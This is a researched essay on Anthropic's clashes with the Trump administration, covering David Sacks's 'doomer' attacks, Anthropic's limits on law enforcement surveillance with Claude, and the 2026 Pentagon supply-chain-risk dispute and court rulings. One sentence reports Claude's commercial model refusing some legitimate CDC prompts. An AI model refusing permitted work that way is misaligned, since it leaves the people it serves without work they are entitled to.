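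In August he turned to the predictions themselves. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X, in a post that Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, summarized on August 11. Sacks argued that:

- No single model had raced ahead of the rest. The leading companies kept overtaking one another, which stopped any of them from gaining unchecked power.
- Open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost.
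- General models would leave plenty of specialized work for startups to do.
- AI still needed people to give it context, prompt it, check its output and set its goals.

He concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

This was a fair reply to people who had expected one AI to improve itself suddenly and leave every rival behind, but a weaker one to Amodei, because competition between labs does not protect jobs and his three-month-old forecast covered up to five years. Lichtenberg also pointed to a survey that showed layoffs jumping 140 percent in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates."

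The Wall Street Journal published a profile of Amodei on September 18. According to Crouse, the Journal's sources said Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it would not go along with his agenda. He saw the company as one of a group of "AI doomers" using regulation to slow progress. Fudzilla adds that Sacks accused Amodei of wanting maximum government power. On the podcast he had said much the same about Moskovitz and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who had just joined Anthropic's board.

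Amodei told Big Technology that summer, "I get really angry when someone's like, 'This guy's a doomer.'" His father died in 2006 of an illness that killed about half of the people who had it, and within four years a new treatment could cure 95 percent of patients. Amodei said this was why he understood what faster science could do.

Sacks made two of his best-known remarks later, in October, when he accused Anthropic of a "woke AI" agenda and made the "foe of the Trump administration" comment that Axios reported. When he talked about "woke AI" in May, he was referring to Google's image generator and Biden's executive order.

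### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could kill everyone, published a long rebuttal soon after the podcast came out. He called much of the podcast "Obvious Nonsense" and took it as a warning to Anthropic to back off.

Mowshowitz argued that Sacks had picked an odd target. Until then, he wrote, Anthropic had worked quietly as an insider and tried not to antagonize anyone. It played down catastrophic risk in public, and Amodei talked constantly about beating China. It won major concessions on SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, and still declined to endorse the result. Many people who feared AI thought the company had sold out, which made it an unlikely center for a doomer network.

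He also thought the Biden hires could be explained by the change of government, which had put experienced people on the job market. Anthropic, he said, was "simply snapping up talent that was available." This is plausible, though the company still chose which of them to hire.

Mowshowitz was less convincing on fundraising. He noted that Amodei made his job forecast just after Anthropic closed a funding round, too late to help raise that money, but the company completed another round by early September. He also treated the podcast's hosts as if they all agreed, and so missed that Sacks had partly defended Anthropic's sincerity.

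He did not defend Anthropic on everything. He found Amodei's job forecast too aggressive, thought the lobbying against the moratorium had been a misstep given the reaction, and could see why the hires looked bad to Sacks. He thought reasonable people could disagree about the Gulf deal.

### Rival explanations of the hostility

Sacks presented the quarrel as one about policy. In his view, rules like Biden's would make the United States lose the AI race, and Anthropic was employing people who still wanted them. In October 2025 Albergotti partly agreed, writing in Semafor that there was a "real, philosophical divide" over the technology and that Amodei and Clark weren't faking their fears. But policy can't explain the whole quarrel, because Sacks had also called people in Anthropic's circle Trump haters, which is a complaint about loyalty.

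Amodei thought the White House was angry mainly about loyalty. In an angry message to staff, which leaked in March 2026 during a fight with the Pentagon, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise." He said OpenAI's leaders had done both. But he also gave reasons that were partly about policy, citing Anthropic's support for regulation and its honesty about job losses. He later apologized for the message's tone.

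Kahn thinks Amodei was probably right. Mark Zuckerberg's experience gives this some support. Zuckerberg had angered Trump by suspending him from Facebook after the Capitol attack of January 2021. But he gave to Trump's inauguration and put a Trump ally on Meta's board, and he largely escaped the kind of attacks Anthropic suffered. None of the complaints Albergotti reported in May 2025 was about money or praise, but officials would be unlikely to admit such a motive.

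Others blame Anthropic's political judgment. "They're politically naive," an administration official told Politico in June 2026, during a later dispute over the security of one of Anthropic's models. Albergotti argued more gently in his 2026 column that Anthropic shared many of the administration's economic goals and could have avoided the conflict, but kept making small differences look large. His first example was Amodei's job forecast.

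Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI lobbies for AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated how much relationships and money matter in Washington. He also thought it might be willing to accept the consequences of doing what it believed was right. The events of 2025 fit that second explanation better than naivety. Amodei's policy advisers had urged caution about standing up to Trump, according to Fudzilla's summary of the Journal profile. And by the time Anthropic passed over the Republican candidate in June, Albergotti had already reported that its hires were angering the White House.

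## What did Anthropic refuse to let law enforcement do with Claude?

Anthropic refused to let government contractors use Claude for some federal law enforcement work, including surveillance of US citizens. The refusal became public on September 17, 2025, nine days after the company endorsed SB 53 and during a publicity tour of Washington.

Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had recently asked Anthropic for an exception to its usage policy, and that Anthropic had refused. Two anonymous senior officials told him the policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because those agencies conduct surveillance. They also said the refusals had deepened hostility to Anthropic inside the administration. Anthropic declined to comment.

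Albergotti did not name the contractors or say how many requests they had made. He also gave no detail about the tasks, which makes the dispute hard to judge, because "surveillance" could mean anything from following one suspect under a warrant to searching millions of people's messages.

Reports of the refusals rely on two people who were complaining about them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a source familiar with the matter who confirmed that Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for domestic surveillance, but it adds nothing about the contractors. An Anthropic representative instead talked to Gizmodo about the company's work for intelligence agencies.

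### How the restriction worked

Customers must agree to Anthropic's usage policy to use Claude. A new version took effect on September 15, two days before Albergotti's article. Gizmodo quotes its section on "Criminal Justice, Censorship, Surveillance, or Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes." The section barred customers from using Claude to make criminal justice decisions, to pick out content for a government to censor, or to target or track a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent."

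The contractors had probably made their requests under the previous version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which was blunter. It banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application," with two exceptions:

- Back-office work, such as training, call center support, accounting and summarizing documents.
- Analyzing data to find missing people, including victims of human trafficking, and related work that did not violate anyone's civil liberties.

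The 2024 policy also named facial recognition and predictive policing as forbidden kinds of tracking. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025), the new wording was meant to be clearer and did not change what the company allowed. So under either version, the FBI could use Claude to summarize paperwork but not to track people.

Anthropic's ability to enforce these rules depended on the version of Claude. The ordinary commercial model sometimes refuses requests, and Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect harmful use and intervene. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*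 (2026) describes the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to comply.

### The exceptions Anthropic had already made

The contractors had some reason to think an exception was possible. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could tailor its restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judged the safeguards adequate. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a record kept by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, indicates that this clause remained in the September 2025 version.

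Anthropic had already used that freedom for intelligence work. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The other restrictions, including those on weapons design and censorship, stayed in place. In June 2025, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced a set of models for classified work. These models refused less often when users gave them classified material.

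By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon users also allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But those terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was much more willing to help the government study foreign threats than monitor people in the United States.

A contractor that Anthropic refused could not always switch to another company's model. The officials told Albergotti that Claude, which the government could get through Amazon's GovCloud service, was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work. For less sensitive work, contractors could turn to OpenAI or Google, which also supplied the government. Albergotti did not say which kind of work the refused contractors were doing.

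### How OpenAI's rule differed

OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals." Albergotti took this to mean that OpenAI accepted legal monitoring by the police.

If he was right, the two companies differed over whose permission counted. A detective with a warrant has legal authority to read a suspect's messages but not the suspect's consent. OpenAI's rule would probably have let the detective use its model for that, while Anthropic's would not. OpenAI's position is uncertain because the phrase does not specify who must give authorization, and the company did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

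Albergotti also wrote that other AI companies gave more specific examples than Anthropic and often made allowances for law enforcement. The only example he quoted was OpenAI's phrase, which isn't very specific. It was more permissive than Anthropic's wording but not obviously clearer.

### Were the officials' complaints fair?

The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on politics. The rule's age counts against this, because it shows that Anthropic did not invent the rule to frustrate Trump's FBI. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already barred tracking and law enforcement applications while Biden was president, and Albergotti noted that the position had long been in effect.

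Anthropic could still have enforced an old rule unevenly, and its power to grant exceptions by contract would have made that easy to do and hard to detect. To show bias, the officials needed a comparison, such as a similar request that Anthropic had approved under Biden, but Albergotti's article contains none. Anthropic was also expanding its work for Trump's national security agencies that summer, including through its Pentagon contract, which would be odd if it were withholding its product out of dislike for the president.

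The complaint about vague terms is better supported. Anthropic's policy didn't define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement setting, and the phrase doesn't appear in the 2024 version. The company had admitted in August that its old list of exceptions "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted." For example, if an agent had wanted Claude to summarize emails the FBI had seized from a suspect, the agent could have cited the exception for summarizing documents, and Anthropic could have cited the ban on tracking people's communications.

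Anthropic has since filled in some of these gaps. The current *Usage Policy* bans "monitoring in law enforcement investigations," extends the ban on tracking to the analysis of data collected earlier, and allows police to use Claude for legal research. These additions suggest that the 2025 wording was unclear, though mostly in borderline cases. The 2025 policy clearly did not allow police to track a suspect's movements without consent.

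One official also complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The official was right, since the 2024 policy allowed data analysis for missing-person cases only if it respected people's "liberty, civil liberties, or human rights," which is moral language. Gizmodo made little of the accusation and argued that the matter was as much legal as moral, because police have carried out surveillance without warrants before and a company that stays out of it also protects itself. That could be true, but Gizmodo offered no evidence that fear of legal trouble motivated Anthropic's decision.

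The official's complaint is accurate but doesn't show that Anthropic did anything wrong. Companies often make moral judgments about their customers, but it was unusual for a supplier to do so when the customer was the government and the use might well have been legal.

### Can a supplier limit lawful government use?

Albergotti mostly sided with the officials in the article. He wrote that an agency that buys Microsoft Office can list weapons in an Excel spreadsheet as freely as pencils, but an agency that pays for an AI model could find out later that it may not use the model for something it needs. He added that people in government contracting generally frown on suppliers who "pick and choose" how agencies use their software.

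The point about finding out later is weak in this case, because Anthropic's policy was public and the contractors knew enough about it to ask for an exception.

A bigger problem with the Excel comparison is that agents still have to do the watching when an agency uses Excel to list the people it is monitoring, whereas a model like Claude can read the messages itself and suggest who looks suspicious. The number of agents then no longer limits how much surveillance an agency can do. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), an essay responding to Albergotti's report, similarly argued that the deeper issue was how AI changes what privacy and surveillance mean.

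Amodei later made the same case to the Pentagon, writing in an email that AI changes what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address." If he is right, knowing that a use is lawful is less reassuring. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Microsoft doesn't have this worry about Excel, and a supplier that knows its product can go wrong in this way has good reason to restrict it.

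But this doesn't settle who should decide. Congress and the courts set the limits on police surveillance and have the authority to fix the law if it is out of date, whereas voters can't remove Amodei. A supplier's ban can also be too broad. Anthropic's ban covered tracking a murder suspect under a warrant, a use most people would presumably support.

Normally the government would solve much of this problem by buying from another company, and Anthropic would lose the sale. Albergotti expected something like that to happen eventually. He thought the quality of Anthropic's models was protecting the company for the time being, but that its politics could end up hurting its government business. The officials' case is therefore strongest for top secret work where Claude was the only good option, because Anthropic's terms nearly determined what the government could do with AI there, though the government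 could have remedied this by clearing more models.

### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

Domestic surveillance was at issue again in early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Amodei refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a designation that can shut a company out of defense contracts. Sources give different dates for the label because they describe different steps. Hegseth announced it on X on February 27, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). He made the formal determination on March 3, which is the best date for the label. Anthropic received the letter on March 4, and a defense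 official confirmed the notice to reporters on March 5, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have split. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one law, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who did not think Congress meant that law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on November 20, Morse (2026), in *The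 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.
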